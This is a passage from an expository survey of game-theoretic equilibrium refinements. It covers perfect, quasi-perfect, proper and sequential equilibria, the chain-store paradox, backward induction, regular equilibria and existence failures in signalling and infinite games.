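Kreps and Wilson had a more intuitive motivation. A player at an information set that equilibrium play never reaches would look for another strategy profile that could have led there and take her beliefs from that. They called such beliefs structurally consistent and claimed that all consistent beliefs have this property. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, showed that the claim is false. Van Damme thinks the intuition was at fault, because a player who now believes that the others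 have been following a different profile should presumably optimize against that profile, whereas sequential rationality requires her to expect the original one from then on. Kohlberg and Philip Reny later gave consistency another foundation, based on how players assign probabilities to events they thought impossible.

### Whose mistakes should a player worry about?

Selten's 1975 definition of perfect equilibrium for game trees assigns each information set to a separate agent with the payoffs of the player who moves there. A profile is extensive-form perfect if it is a perfect equilibrium of the game among these agents. Mistakes at different information sets are independent, so a player has to allow for her own future mistakes as well as other players'.

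Van Damme shows with a small tree that this can change the outcome. Player 1 can hand a decision to player 2 or keep it. If player 2 decides, the good choice gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 2. If player 1 decides, the good choice gives them 1 each. A bad choice by either player gives both 0. Suppose player 1 chooses badly by mistake with probability δ and player 2 with probability ε. Player 1's expected payoff is then 1 − ε if she hands over the decision and 1 − δ if she keeps it. If she thinks she is more likely to make a mistake than player 2 (δ > ε), she hands it over, and this remains optimal as both probabilities go to zero. The outcome (1, 2) is thus extensive-form perfect.

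But keeping the decision and choosing well guarantees player 1 a payoff of 1, while handing over gives her 1 or 0 depending on player 2, so handing over is weakly dominated in the normal form. To exclude it, van Damme introduced quasi-perfect equilibrium in *A relation between perfect equilibria in extensive form games and proper equilibria* (1984). In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, each player's plan at every information set is optimal against the others' small mistakes, assuming she will carry out the rest of her own plan without mistakes. Player 1 compares 1 − ε from handing over with 1 from keeping the decision, so she keeps it, and the only quasi-perfect equilibrium outcome is (1, 1).

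Mertens found a game in which the two concepts have no equilibrium in common. Two players vote on which of them will make a decision that both want made correctly. If they vote for the same player, she decides. If each votes for the other, the correct decision is made automatically. If each votes for herself, a fair coin toss determines who decides. The decider isn't told whether she was chosen by vote or by coin toss. In the version Hillas and Kohlberg suggest, a correct decision gives both players 10, while a wrong one gives the decider 0 and the other player 1.

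Let the players err with probabilities δ₁ and δ₂ when they decide, and suppose δ₁ ≥ δ₂.

- If player 2 votes for player 1, then player 1 avoids all risk by voting for player 2. Voting for herself costs her 10δ₁ on average.
- If player 2 votes for herself, voting for player 2 costs player 1 9δ₂. Voting for herself costs 5δ₁ + 4.5δ₂, which is at least 9.5δ₂.

Player 1 therefore strictly prefers to vote for player 2. In every extensive-form perfect equilibrium, at least one player votes for the other with certainty. Under quasi-perfection, player 1 ignores her own δ₁, so she loses nothing by voting for herself in the first case and 4.5δ₂ in the second, while she loses 9δ₂ by voting for player 2. Player 2 reasons the same way, so both vote for themselves.

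Mertens concluded that quasi-perfect equilibrium is the better concept, but Blume and Meier see a flaw in it too. Suppose a single player can take a payoff of 1 immediately or go on to a second choice between 1 and 0. Quasi-perfection lets her go on because it assumes she is certain she won't make a mistake later, even though she gains nothing by taking that risk. Blume and Meier's refinement makes each player treat her own future mistakes as possible but infinitely less likely than everyone else's. This rules out both the needless risk here and the needless handover in van Damme's tree. Such an equilibrium exists in every finite tree in which players remember what they knew and did.

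### How the concepts are related

Every extensive-form perfect equilibrium is a sequential equilibrium when paired with suitable beliefs. The completely mixed profiles that justify it also generate beliefs at every information set, and by compactness some subsequence of those beliefs converges. Each player's choice is optimal against every profile in the sequence, so by continuity it is optimal at the limit. The game among agents has a perfect equilibrium, so every finite tree with perfect recall (players never forget what they knew or did) has a sequential equilibrium.

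Every sequential equilibrium is subgame perfect, and every subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Extensive-form perfect and quasi-perfect equilibria are both sequential. Extensive-form perfect equilibria can use strategies that are weakly dominated in the normal form, but quasi-perfect equilibria never do. Sequential equilibrium is weaker than both because it requires optimality only at the limit. For example, if all players move at once, play reaches every information set, so every Nash equilibrium is sequential, including those with weakly dominated strategies. These differences disappear for generic tree payoffs.

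Properness links these concepts to the normal form. Van Damme proved that a proper equilibrium of a normal form yields a quasi-perfect, and therefore sequential, equilibrium in every tree with that normal form. Kohlberg and Mertens independently obtained the sequential version. The reasoning is short:

1. Take an ε-proper profile and an information set h. Since the profile is completely mixed, play reaches h with positive probability.
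2. Suppose that a move c at h is not part of any optimal way for the player to continue. Take any of her pure strategies that can reach h and prescribes c there.
3. Replace everything this strategy prescribes from h onwards with an optimal continuation. The new strategy earns strictly more, so by ε-properness the old one has at most ε times its probability.
4. The player has finitely many pure strategies, so c becomes vanishingly rare at h compared with optimal moves as ε goes to zero. In the limit she plays only optimal moves at h.

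No step of the argument depends on the rest of the tree, so one proper equilibrium works for every tree with the same payoff table. In van Damme's pair of games, properness selects "In and Top" against Left using only the table. This is also the subgame perfect equilibrium when player 2 observes entry.

Every proper equilibrium is quasi-perfect in every tree with the same normal form, but the converse is false. Hillas's *On the Relation Between Perfect Equilibria in Extensive Form Games* gives an example of an equilibrium that is quasi-perfect in every such tree but is not proper. The converse fails because properness compares all of a player's strategies with each other, while quasi-perfection compares only the moves available at each point in a tree. The two conditions are equivalent if the same sequence of completely mixed profiles must justify the equilibrium in every tree.

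### The chain-store paradox

All these concepts assume that a player who has deviated will behave sensibly afterwards. Selten objected to his own principle in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). In it, a chain store plays the entry game in a series of towns, against a different entrant each time, and every entrant sees what happened earlier.

Suppose there are twenty towns. In the last one the chain store has no later entrants to deter, so it acquiesces, and the entrant enters whatever happened before. Fighting in the nineteenth town therefore can't deter the twentieth entrant, so the chain store acquiesces there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town. With the payoffs used above, the chain store gets 1 in each town and 20 in total. If it could deter the first 17 entrants and acquiesced to the last three, it would get 17 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 54.

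Selten found the argument logically valid but did not expect well-informed people to follow it, and he thought explaining their behaviour would require a theory of limited rationality. The induction is especially strange after a deviation. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that even if the chain store has fought every previous entrant, the next entrant must still be sure that the store will acquiesce.

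Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed that players should assign subjective probabilities to every later move instead of treating it as certain. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, kept the equilibrium framework and put the uncertainty into the payoffs. In their model an entrant gets 0 from staying out, b if the incumbent acquiesces and b − 1 if it fights. An ordinary incumbent loses 1 by fighting, but with a small probability the incumbent is "tough" and prefers to fight. Because only the incumbent knows its type, the game has no proper subgames, so they used sequential equilibrium.

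When n entrants remain, including the current one, the current entrant stays out if it thinks the incumbent is tough with probability above b^n. If b = 1/2 and the initial probability is 1/10, every entrant stays out except possibly the last three, because 1/10 is between b^4 = 1/16 and b^3 = 1/8.

The third-last entrant enters, and an ordinary incumbent fights with probability 1/3. The total probability of a fight is 1/10 + (9/10)(1/3) = 2/5, so entry is worth 1/2 − 2/5 = 1/10 on average. If a fight occurs, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the incumbent is tough to (1/10)/(2/5) = 1/4, which leaves the second-last entrant indifferent about entering. If the incumbent acquiesced even once, it would reveal that it is ordinary and all later entrants would enter, so with more than four entrants left an ordinary incumbent would certainly fight.

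The limit on how many entrants come in doesn't depend on the number of towns. With a hundred towns, the first 97 entrants stay out. Even if the initial probability is only 1/1000, at most the last nine enter.

Milgrom and Roberts got similar results without an incumbent that enjoys fighting. Their entrants assign a tiny probability to the incumbent following a rule of always fighting, and another tiny probability to it always acquiescing. Milgrom and Roberts trace Selten's result to his assumption that the payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. When entrants have a little doubt, they can learn something from the incumbent's past behaviour.

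These models explain deterrence well, but they do so by changing the game, and backward reasoning still determines play in the last few towns. The kind of doubt also matters. If the only suspicion were that the incumbent might always acquiesce, it would deter nobody. So the models don't settle whether Selten's induction is right for the game he described.

### Does rationality require backward induction?

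Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that if the players' rationality is common knowledge in a game where everyone observes all moves, play reaches the backward-induction outcome. Ken Binmore, Philip Reny and others object that players can't keep assuming common knowledge of rationality after a deviation. Someone who sees a move that no rational player would make has learned that the other player may not be rational, so she has no reason to predict rational play from then on.

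One response is to rely only on what players do at nodes that play reaches. *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann 1998) does this for Rosenthal's game, in which two players take turns to stop or pass. Passing makes later payoffs larger, but if the other player stops on the next move, the player who passed gets less than she would have by stopping. If it is common knowledge that players choose rationally at every node that play reaches, the game ends at the first move. Suppose instead that the latest node at which it could end came later. If play reached that node, the player who moved just before it would have passed while knowing that the other would stop next. She would have done better by stopping, which contradicts her rationality.

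For games in general, the dispute is about what a player would believe if play reached a node that it does not in fact reach. Aumann proved that common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction, while Robert Stalnaker proved that it does not. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, shows that both theorems are correct because they interpret the condition "if the player were to reach this node" differently. Roughly, Aumann assumes that reaching the node would not change the players' expectations about later play, while Stalnaker allows that it could.

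Dieter Balkenborg and Eyal Winter (1994), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction*, show that backward induction requires only that each player know the others will be rational at later nodes. She need not think that they were rational at earlier ones. This matches Selten's account of mistakes as momentary lapses that don't predict future play. That view is reasonable after one unexpected entry, but much less so after a chain store has fought seventeen entrants in a row, since seventeen independent lapses are far less likely than a policy of fighting.

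Hillas and Kohlberg defend a more modest use of backward induction, as a test of a proposed equilibrium. An equilibrium in which the entrant stays out fails this test. If a rational entrant went in, the incumbent's only sensible reply would be to acquiesce, which would make entry profitable. If the test had instead confirmed that entry was a mistake, Hillas and Kohlberg would not insist on any particular prediction of what happens after it.

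## In which games does a refinement remove nothing?

A non-empty refinement can't remove anything from a game with a single equilibrium, such as the Top/Bottom game. In almost every normal-form game, perfect equilibrium, proper equilibrium and strategic stability also remove nothing, however many equilibria the game has.

Suppose a coordination game gives both players 10 at (Top, Left), 1 at (Bottom, Right) and 0 otherwise. It has two pure equilibria and a mixed one, in which Top and Left each have probability 1/11. In the mixed equilibrium each player expects 10/11, less than in either pure equilibrium. It is still both perfect and proper, because it is completely mixed. The refinements removed equilibria from the examples in earlier sections, but the normal forms of those games all contain ties. Harsanyi's concept of a regular equilibrium explains why the ties matter.

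### Regular and quasi-strict equilibria

Let u_i(a, s) be player i's payoff from the pure strategy a if the others play as in s, and let u_i(s) be her payoff from s itself. Every equilibrium s solves the equations

s_i(a) · [u_i(a, s) − u_i(s)] = 0

for every player i and pure strategy a, because a player either doesn't use a or earns exactly her equilibrium payoff from it. For each player, leave out one strategy that s uses. Its probability is whatever the others leave over, and its equation follows from theirs. There are now as many equations as unknown probabilities.

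An equilibrium is regular if the Jacobian of this system, the matrix of partial derivatives of the left-hand sides with respect to the probabilities, is non-singular there, meaning that its determinant isn't zero. Ritzberger (1992), in *The Theory of Normal Form Games from the Differentiable Viewpoint*, introduced a definition of this kind and showed that it has the same properties as the earlier ones. The implicit function theorem applies at a regular equilibrium, so a small change in the payoffs moves the equilibrium slightly and smoothly, and no second equilibrium appears next to it.

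An equilibrium is quasi-strict if every player gives positive probability to all her pure best responses. Every regular equilibrium is quasi-strict. If s doesn't use the strategy a, every entry in a's row of the Jacobian is zero except possibly the diagonal entry, u_i(a, s) − u_i(s), which is therefore a factor of the determinant. If a were a best response, this entry would be zero and so would the determinant. In a strict equilibrium every row has this form and every diagonal entry is negative, so strict equilibria are regular.

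An equilibrium is therefore regular when unused strategies earn strictly less than used ones and the equations that make players indifferent among their used strategies are non-singular. *Extreme Equilibria* (2026) defines regularity this way.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi showed in 1973 that almost all normal-form games have only regular equilibria. Counting equations and unknowns suggests why. Given the pure strategies that each player uses, the unknowns are their probabilities. Each player must be indifferent among the strategies she uses, which gives as many equations as unknowns. If an unused strategy is also a best response, there is one equation too many, and for almost all payoffs no probabilities satisfy them all.

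Harsanyi constructed a polynomial map that recovers a game from one of its equilibria and a shortened list of its payoffs. The map's derivative is singular exactly where the equilibrium is irregular. By Sard's theorem, the values a smooth map takes at such points form a set of measure zero, so the set of games with an irregular equilibrium has measure zero.

Harsanyi's paper *Oddness of the Number of Equilibrium Points* also shows that the games without a finite, odd number of equilibria form a closed set. A game with a finite, odd number of equilibria therefore still has a finite, odd number after any sufficiently small change in payoffs.

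"Almost all" refers to the whole space of payoff tables, so the theorem implies nothing about classes of games that are themselves negligible in that space. Potential games are one such class, because a potential exists only if the payoffs satisfy certain equations. *Regular Potential Games* (2017) therefore proves separately that almost all potential games are regular.

### Why regular equilibria pass the tests

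Van Damme (1981), in *Regular equilibrium points of n-person games in normal form*, proved that every regular equilibrium is perfect and proper. The argument for perfection starts from a regular equilibrium s.

1. Give every unused pure strategy a tiny probability and hold these probabilities fixed.
2. The players' payoffs from their used strategies change slightly. Because the indifference equations are non-singular, a small adjustment to the probabilities of the used strategies makes every player exactly indifferent again.
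3. The unused strategies earned strictly less against s, so they still earn less against this nearby profile.
4. The new profile is completely mixed, and s is a best response to it. As the tiny probabilities go to zero, the new profile converges to s, so s is perfect.

The tiny probabilities in step 1 were arbitrary, so s survives every kind of small mistake, while perfection requires it to survive only one. Under Kohlberg and Mertens's definition, a set of equilibria is strategically stable if every slightly perturbed game has an equilibrium near the set and no smaller closed set has this property. For any small mistakes, step 2 produces an equilibrium of the perturbed game near s, so s also forms a strategically stable set on its own.

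Properness requires the tiny probabilities to be far smaller for worse mistakes. If two unused strategies earn the same against s, which one is worse depends on the slightly altered profile, and that profile depends on their probabilities. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a consistent choice of probabilities exists, as in Myerson's existence proof.

All three refinements therefore keep every Nash equilibrium of almost every normal-form game. Du (2026), in *A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium*, writes that they have "no bite in generic normal-form games", whereas a refinement based on how players adjust over time does remove equilibria there. Van Damme reports a result of Faruk Gul and colleagues that almost every game with k pure equilibria has at least k − 1 mixed ones, so the three refinements also keep many mixed equilibria.

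Regularity is sufficient for passing the tests, but it isn't necessary. If a game has only one equilibrium, that equilibrium passes every test that at least one equilibrium must pass, whether or not it is regular. In a two-player game, a unique equilibrium is always regular, because *Regularity and Stability of Equilibrium Points of Bimatrix Games* proves that a two-player game with finitely many equilibria has at least one regular equilibrium. Some three-player games have no quasi-strict equilibrium, and hence no regular one.

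### The entry game without its tie

The entry game has an irregular normal form because the incumbent gets 3 in both stay-out cells. Suppose that its payoff from (stay out, fight) is 3 + ε instead, and again let p be the probability of entry and q the probability that the incumbent plans to fight. The two equations are

p(1 − p)(2 − 3q) = 0 and q(1 − q)[ε − (1 + ε)p] = 0.

If ε = 0 and p = 0, both derivatives with respect to q are zero, so the Jacobian is singular at every point of the segment on which the entrant stays out. This reflects the fact that q can change there without disturbing the equilibrium. The points inside the segment are still quasi-strict, because the incumbent uses both of its best responses and the entrant strictly prefers to stay out. A quasi-strict equilibrium therefore need not be regular.

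At a payoff of 3.01, so that ε = 0.01, the three equilibria found earlier are all regular.

| Equilibrium | p | q | Determinant of the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Enter, acquiesce) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (Stay out, fight) | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Mixed | 1/101 | 2/3 | about −0.0066 |

(Stay out, fight) is now strict. Planning to fight raises the incumbent's payoff by 0.01 if the entrant stays out and lowers it by 1 if the entrant comes in, so the plan is optimal when the probability of entry is below 1/101. Perfection holds the payoffs fixed while the probability of mistakes shrinks to zero, so the probability of mistaken entry eventually falls below 1/101. The same argument works for any positive bonus, however small.

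When the payoff is 2.99, (enter, acquiesce) is the only equilibrium left, so the refinements remove nothing there either. They remove something only when the payoff is exactly 3.

### The ties that a tree creates

The tie in the entry game comes from the structure of the tree, so these results don't mean that refinements are useful only by coincidence. The two stay-out cells share an endpoint, so they must give the incumbent the same payoff. Changing that payoff to 3.01 only in the cell where the incumbent plans to fight would give it an extra 0.01 for planning a fight that never took place.

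The tree has three endpoints and two players, so it has six payoffs, while the table has eight. The tables that come from this tree therefore form a set of measure zero among all two-by-two tables, and we can't conclude anything about them from Harsanyi's theorem. As van Damme points out, the same is true of any non-trivial game tree. We should vary the payoffs at a tree's endpoints to find out whether a refinement matters for games with that tree.

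In the entry game, perfect equilibrium still removes the segment after any small change of this kind, because an incumbent that faces entry strictly prefers to acquiesce. The refinement therefore changes the prediction for an open set of tree payoffs.

The size of that set depends on the distribution of payoffs. If we draw all six payoffs independently from the same continuous distribution, the incumbent has a preferred response to entry. Whether the refinement removes anything then depends on where the entrant's payoff from staying out ranks among its three possible payoffs.

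| Entrant's payoff from staying out | Probability | What perfect equilibrium removes |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the three | 1/3 | Nothing |
| Highest of the three | 1/3 | Some of the incumbent's plans, but no outcome |
| In the middle, above what the preferred response gives | 1/6 | Some of the incumbent's plans, but no outcome |
| In the middle, below what the preferred response gives | 1/6 | The outcome in which the entrant stays out |

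In the first row, perfect equilibrium removes nothing. The entrant always enters, so the incumbent must choose its preferred response, and the Nash equilibrium is unique. In the last row, the incumbent can keep the entrant out only by threatening a response it would not want to carry out, as in Selten's example.

If all players move at once, every cell of the payoff table is a separate endpoint of the game tree. Varying the payoffs in the tree is then the same as varying those in the table, so requiring equilibria to be perfect, proper or strategically stable again removes nothing for almost all payoffs.

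### What is true for almost all tree payoffs

Kreps and Wilson proved that games with generic tree payoffs have finitely many equilibrium outcomes, and that these outcomes depend continuously on the payoffs. They also showed that, for almost all tree payoffs, every outcome of their sequential equilibria is also an outcome of one of Selten's extensive-form perfect equilibria, and almost all sequential strategy profiles are perfect. In *The Algebraic Geometry of Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, Blume and Zame (1994) strengthened this result by proving that, for almost all tree payoffs, the two sets of strategy profiles are identical.

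The proof starts from a similarity between the definitions. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of games with small mistakes and the true payoffs. A sequential equilibrium is the same kind of limit, except that the payoffs may differ from the true ones as long as they converge to them. In the "brittle" two-by-two game, both players choosing the second strategy is sequential but not perfect. If that cell paid 1/k instead of 0, the equilibrium would be strict and would survive sufficiently small mistakes. As k grows, 1/k converges to the true payoff of 0.

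The freedom to vary the payoffs helps only in exceptional cases, and the reason is that polynomial inequalities define all these objects. A set that finitely many such inequalities define is semi-algebraic. The Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, a result from mathematical logic, implies that the sets of perfect and sequential equilibria are semi-algebraic even though their definitions involve phrases like "for every ε there is". Semi-algebraic functions are continuous except on a closed set of lower dimension. Blume and Zame then argue by contradiction:

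1. Suppose that some sequential equilibria are not perfect for a set of tree payoffs with positive measure. Within some open set of payoffs u, we can then choose a sequential equilibrium σ(u) that varies continuously with u and stays at least a fixed distance from every equilibrium of the games with payoffs exactly u and very small mistakes.
2. Since σ(u) is sequential, it is a limit of profiles s_t that are equilibria of games with small mistakes and payoffs u_t, where u_t converges to u.
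3. By continuity, σ(u_t) also converges to σ(u), so σ(u_t) and s_t are eventually very close.
4. But s_t is an equilibrium of a game with payoffs exactly u_t and tiny mistakes, so by step 1 it can't be close to σ(u_t).

Pimienta and Shen's *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* (2010) extends the result to quasi-perfect equilibrium, so perfect, quasi-perfect and sequential equilibrium coincide for almost all tree payoffs. Its example of an exception is van Damme's tree, in which player 1 can make a decision herself or hand it to player 2. The three concepts disagree there because player 1 gets exactly 1 from a good choice, whoever makes it. If a good choice by player 2 gave her 1.01, she would hand over the decision under all three concepts, and if it gave her 0.99, she would keep it. At 1.01 there is also a Nash equilibrium in which she keeps the decision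 because player 2 threatens to choose badly, but all three concepts rule it out.

*The algebraic geometry of perfect and sequential equilibrium* (Luo, Qian and Sun, 2020) proves a similar equivalence for a broader concept that also covers rational behaviour outside equilibrium.

Even for generic tree payoffs, proper equilibrium can rule out equilibria that the other refinements allow. In the game where player 1 chooses between Out, Middle and Bottom in one step, (Out, Left) is sequential, extensive-form perfect and quasi-perfect, since player 2 may think that Bottom is the likelier mistake. It is not proper, because Middle earns player 1 more than Bottom whatever player 2 does. Properness therefore makes Bottom a much rarer mistake than Middle, so Right is the better reply. These comparisons are all strict, so they still hold after any small change in the payoffs at the tree's endpoints.

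## When does a refinement leave a game with no solution?

Every finite game has a perfect equilibrium and a proper equilibrium, but more demanding refinements can rule out every equilibrium. The difference is often whether an equilibrium must survive some sequence of vanishing mistakes or every such sequence. Perfect equilibrium requires surviving only one sequence, so the existence proof can pick any sequence and take a limit of the equilibria of the games with those mistakes. That proof fails when an equilibrium must survive every sequence, because different sequences can lead to different limits.

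### Surviving every small mistake

Akira Okada introduced the more demanding version, strictly perfect equilibrium, in 1981. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean (2014), in *Refinements of Nash equilibrium in potential games*, define both concepts in the same form and replace "there exist sequences" with "for all sequences". A profile s is strictly perfect if, however the mistake probabilities go to zero, the perturbed games have equilibria that converge to s. This game has no such profile:

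| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

L strictly dominates M and R, so the column player chooses L in every equilibrium. The row player is then indifferent, and any mixture of T and B completes an equilibrium. If the column player chooses M by mistake more often than R, the row player's only best response is T, and if R is the more frequent mistake, it is B. A strictly perfect equilibrium must survive both cases, so the row player would have to play T with probability close to one and also B with probability close to one, which is impossible. All of these equilibria are still perfect, because the two mistakes could be equally likely, which would leave the row player indifferent.

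Wu and Jiang had proposed an even stronger test in 1962. An equilibrium is essential if every game with nearly the same payoffs has an equilibrium close to it. Small mistakes by the other players affect a player's expected payoffs just as a small change in the payoff table would, so every essential equilibrium is strictly perfect. The game above therefore has no essential equilibrium either. Even a one-player game with two strategies that both give a payoff of 1 has none, because a tiny bonus for either strategy makes it the only optimal one. Both strategies are still strictly perfect, since there are no opponents to make mistakes.

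For almost all normal-form payoffs these failures don't occur, because every equilibrium is regular. But a tree can produce the tie in the game above. Suppose L ends the game, and after M or R the row player chooses between T and B without knowing which was played. After small changes to the payoffs at the tree's five endpoints, she still prefers T if M is the much more likely mistake and B if R is, so the nearby games on this tree have no strictly perfect equilibrium either. All their equilibria have the same outcome, L, which is one reason to take a set of equilibria as the solution instead of a single one.

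### Strict and quasi-strict equilibria

Strict equilibria are missing far more often. Matching pennies, in which one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ, has none, and neither does the Top/Bottom game. Van Damme reports Melvin Dresher's calculation that if we draw the payoffs of a large game at random, the chance that it has a pure equilibrium is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If the payoffs come from a continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and every pure equilibrium is strict, so about 37% of large random games have no strict equilibrium.

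Quasi-strictness is weaker, since it allows mixing and only requires that unused strategies give a strictly lower payoff than used ones. Henk Norde proved in 1999 that every two-player game has a quasi-strict equilibrium. The following three-player game has none.

The players sit in a circle, and each chooses In or Out. Out earns 0. In earns 1 if the player on her left chooses In, minus 2 if the player on her right does. If the players choose In with probabilities x₁, x₂ and x₃, then In earns

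- player 1: x₃ − 2x₂
- player 2: x₁ − 2x₃
- player 3: x₂ − 2x₁

Suppose that x₁ is positive in some equilibrium.

1. Player 1 is willing to choose In, so x₃ ≥ 2x₂. Hence x₂ is at most 1/2.
2. Player 2 is therefore willing to choose Out, so x₁ ≤ 2x₃. Hence x₃ is positive.
3. Player 3 is willing to choose In, so x₂ ≥ 2x₁. Hence x₂ is positive.
4. Player 2 is also willing to choose In, so x₁ ≥ 2x₃.
5. Together these give x₁ ≥ 2x₃ ≥ 4x₂ ≥ 8x₁, which is impossible if x₁ is positive.

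By symmetry nobody chooses In, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to stay out. Choosing In would also earn 0, so each player has an unused best response and the equilibrium is not quasi-strict.

This equilibrium is nevertheless essential, because equilibria of nearby games can only converge to equilibria of the original game, and there is just one. In the L/M/R game, by contrast, when the row player mixes between T and B, she uses both of her best responses and the equilibrium is quasi-strict, but no equilibrium is strictly perfect.

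### A signalling game with no sequential equilibrium

With infinitely many strategies, even modest refinements can leave a game with no solution. In 1987, Van Damme gave an example with only two moves. Nature draws a type t, which is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The sender learns t and chooses a number x between 0 and 2. The receiver sees x but not t, and chooses y between 0 and 2. The sender gets (x − t)(y − t) and the receiver gets (1 − x)y.

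The receiver's payoff doesn't depend on the type, so his beliefs don't matter. He wants y as large as possible if x is below 1 and as small as possible if x is above 1.

| Sender's choice | Receiver's best response | Type 0 gets | Type 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < 1 | 2 | 2x | 0 |
| x = 1 | any y | y | 2 − y |
| x > 1 | 0 | 0 | 2(2 − x) |

Type 0 can get a payoff as close to 2 as she likes by choosing x just below 1. In equilibrium she must therefore get 2, which requires x = 1 and a response of y = 2. Type 2 can get close to 2 by choosing x just above 1, so she must also choose x = 1, and the response must be y = 0. But the receiver can't tell the types apart when both choose 1. So the game has no equilibrium in which the receiver responds optimally to every x, and hence no sequential equilibrium.

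The game does have Nash equilibria. In one, type 0 chooses 1/2 and type 2 chooses 3/2. The receiver responds optimally to these numbers, to anything below 1/2 and to anything above 3/2, and he responds with 1/x to any x strictly between 1/2 and 3/2. Each type then gets 1. If they chose such an x instead, type 0 would still get 1 and type 2 would get 1 − 2(x − 1)²/x, so neither gains by deviating. This equilibrium depends on responses that the receiver would not want to carry out, which sequential equilibrium is meant to exclude.

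If the sender could only choose multiples of 1/n, an equilibrium would exist in which type 0 chooses 1 − 1/n and type 2 chooses 1 + 1/n. The receiver could tell the types apart by this small difference. As n grows, both choices converge to 1. In the limit the receiver can no longer distinguish the types, but his response would still have to depend on the type.

Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, analyse a close variant and trace many such failures to information that changes abruptly when actions change only slightly. Their simplest example has no Nash equilibrium. Ann chooses a number a between 0 and 1 while Bob chooses b, which is 0 or 1. Ann then learns the product ab and guesses b. She loses a whether or not her guess is right, and if it is wrong she loses a further 1, which Bob gains. Any positive a reveals b,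 so Ann always prefers a smaller positive number. If a = 0, she learns nothing and Bob can make her guess wrong half the time by randomizing, so she would do better with a small positive a.

This kind of problem can arise even without private information. Christopher Harris, Philip Reny and Arthur Robson studied games in which everyone sees all earlier moves, several players may move at once, action sets are compact and payoffs are continuous. In 1995 they found such a game with no subgame perfect equilibrium. In finite versions, later players can use tiny variations in earlier moves as a shared coin toss, but those variations disappear in the limit. As *Dynamic games with (almost) perfect information* (2020) recounts, Harris, Reny and Robson restored existence by adding a public random signal at every stage, which players can use to coordinate instead.

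### Restoring the missing information

Manelli (1996), in *Cheap Talk and Sequential Equilibria in Signaling Games*, proposed a similar repair for signalling games, letting the sender add a message that does not directly affect payoffs. In van Damme's game, both types can then choose x = 1 and announce their type. The receiver is indifferent at x = 1, so he is willing to respond with 2 to one message and 0 to the other. Each type gets 2, her highest possible payoff, so she has no reason to lie. Manelli proved that limits of sequential equilibrium outcomes from finite approximations are always sequential equilibrium outcomes of the game with messages.

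Greinecker and colleagues instead remove the abrupt change in information by assuming that players observe earlier actions through noise, so that the probabilities of different signals vary continuously with the actions. If the receiver saw only a noisy version of x, the choices 1 − 1/n and 1 + 1/n would look almost the same to him, and a sender could not reveal her type with such a small difference. Under this assumption sequential equilibria exist, and in standard finite games their definition selects the same strategies as Kreps and Wilson's. But the assumption excludes games in which a player chooses from a continuum and others see the choice exactly, such as van Damme's.

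A third approach keeps the game as it is and weakens what counts as a solution. Myerson and Reny (2020), in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games*, require each player to be within ε of her best payoff, conditional on any set of signals that has positive probability. They test this with small perturbations of the players' strategies and of nature's probabilities. No single perturbation can give positive probability to each of uncountably many actions, so they use nets, which generalize sequences, and require each action to have positive probability from some point in the net onwards.

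In van Damme's game, type 0 can choose x slightly below 1 and type 2 slightly above, which gives each nearly 2. As both choices approach 1, the strategies have no limit that works, but the probability distribution over outcomes converges. In the limit, x is always 1, and y is 2 for type 0 and 0 for type 2. Myerson and Reny use such limiting distributions as solutions and prove that they exist for a large class of games. However, there may be no strategies in the original game that produce the limiting distribution, so a solution can describe what happens without giving the players a plan that leads to it.

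Myerson and Reny show that solving finite approximations of a game and taking the limit can go badly wrong. In their example, nature draws θ, which is 1 with probability 1/4 and 2 otherwise, and player 1 chooses x between 0 and 1 without knowing θ. Player 2 sees x^θ and tries to guess θ. Player 1 gets a payoff of 1 if player 2 guesses 1, whatever θ is.

Suppose that player 1 can use only finitely many numbers, and let x̄ be the largest of them below 1. If player 2 sees x̄, she knows that θ is 1, because the square of any available number below 1 is smaller than x̄. Player 1 therefore gets 1/4 in every subgame perfect equilibrium, however fine the grid. In the original infinite game, player 1 could choose √x̄ instead, and player 2 would see x̄ whenever θ is 2, which would raise player 1's payoff to at least 3/4. Player 2 can't be fooled in this way in equilibrium, and player 1 gets 0 in every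 Nash equilibrium of the infinite game.

### Mistakes when there are infinitely many strategies

Perfect equilibrium runs into a related difficulty when all players move at once. Replacing "every strategy has positive probability" with "every open set of strategies has positive probability" can make the test too weak. Suppose two players each choose a number between 0 and 1, and each gets 1 if both choose exactly 1, and 0 otherwise. If their mistakes are uniformly distributed, they never hit 1 exactly, so both players can keep choosing at random and earning nothing and still pass the test.

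*A general definition of perfect equilibrium* rules this out by requiring that players eventually make mistakes in each set of actions to which some strategy gives positive probability, including single points. Only the equilibrium in which both players choose 1 survives. Perfect equilibria in this sense exist whenever the strategy space is compact and convex, and payoffs are continuous in the mixed strategies and linear in each player's own mixed strategy.

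In some games, the only equilibria use weakly dominated strategies, as in the earlier game where each player wanted to choose half of the other's number. In another example from the same paper, two players each choose a positive whole number or ∞. A player who chooses n gets 1/n if the other chose n − 1, and otherwise 0. If either player gave some finite number positive probability, the other could earn a positive payoff, and so would use only numbers that are one more than a number the first player uses. The same would then apply to the first player, so each player's smallest number would have to exceed the other's, which is impossible. The only equilibrium is therefore (∞, ∞). But ∞ always earns 0, and every finite number from 2 upwards weakly dominates it. The paper therefore proposes requiring only that an equilibrium strategy be a limit of undominated ones, as ∞ is.

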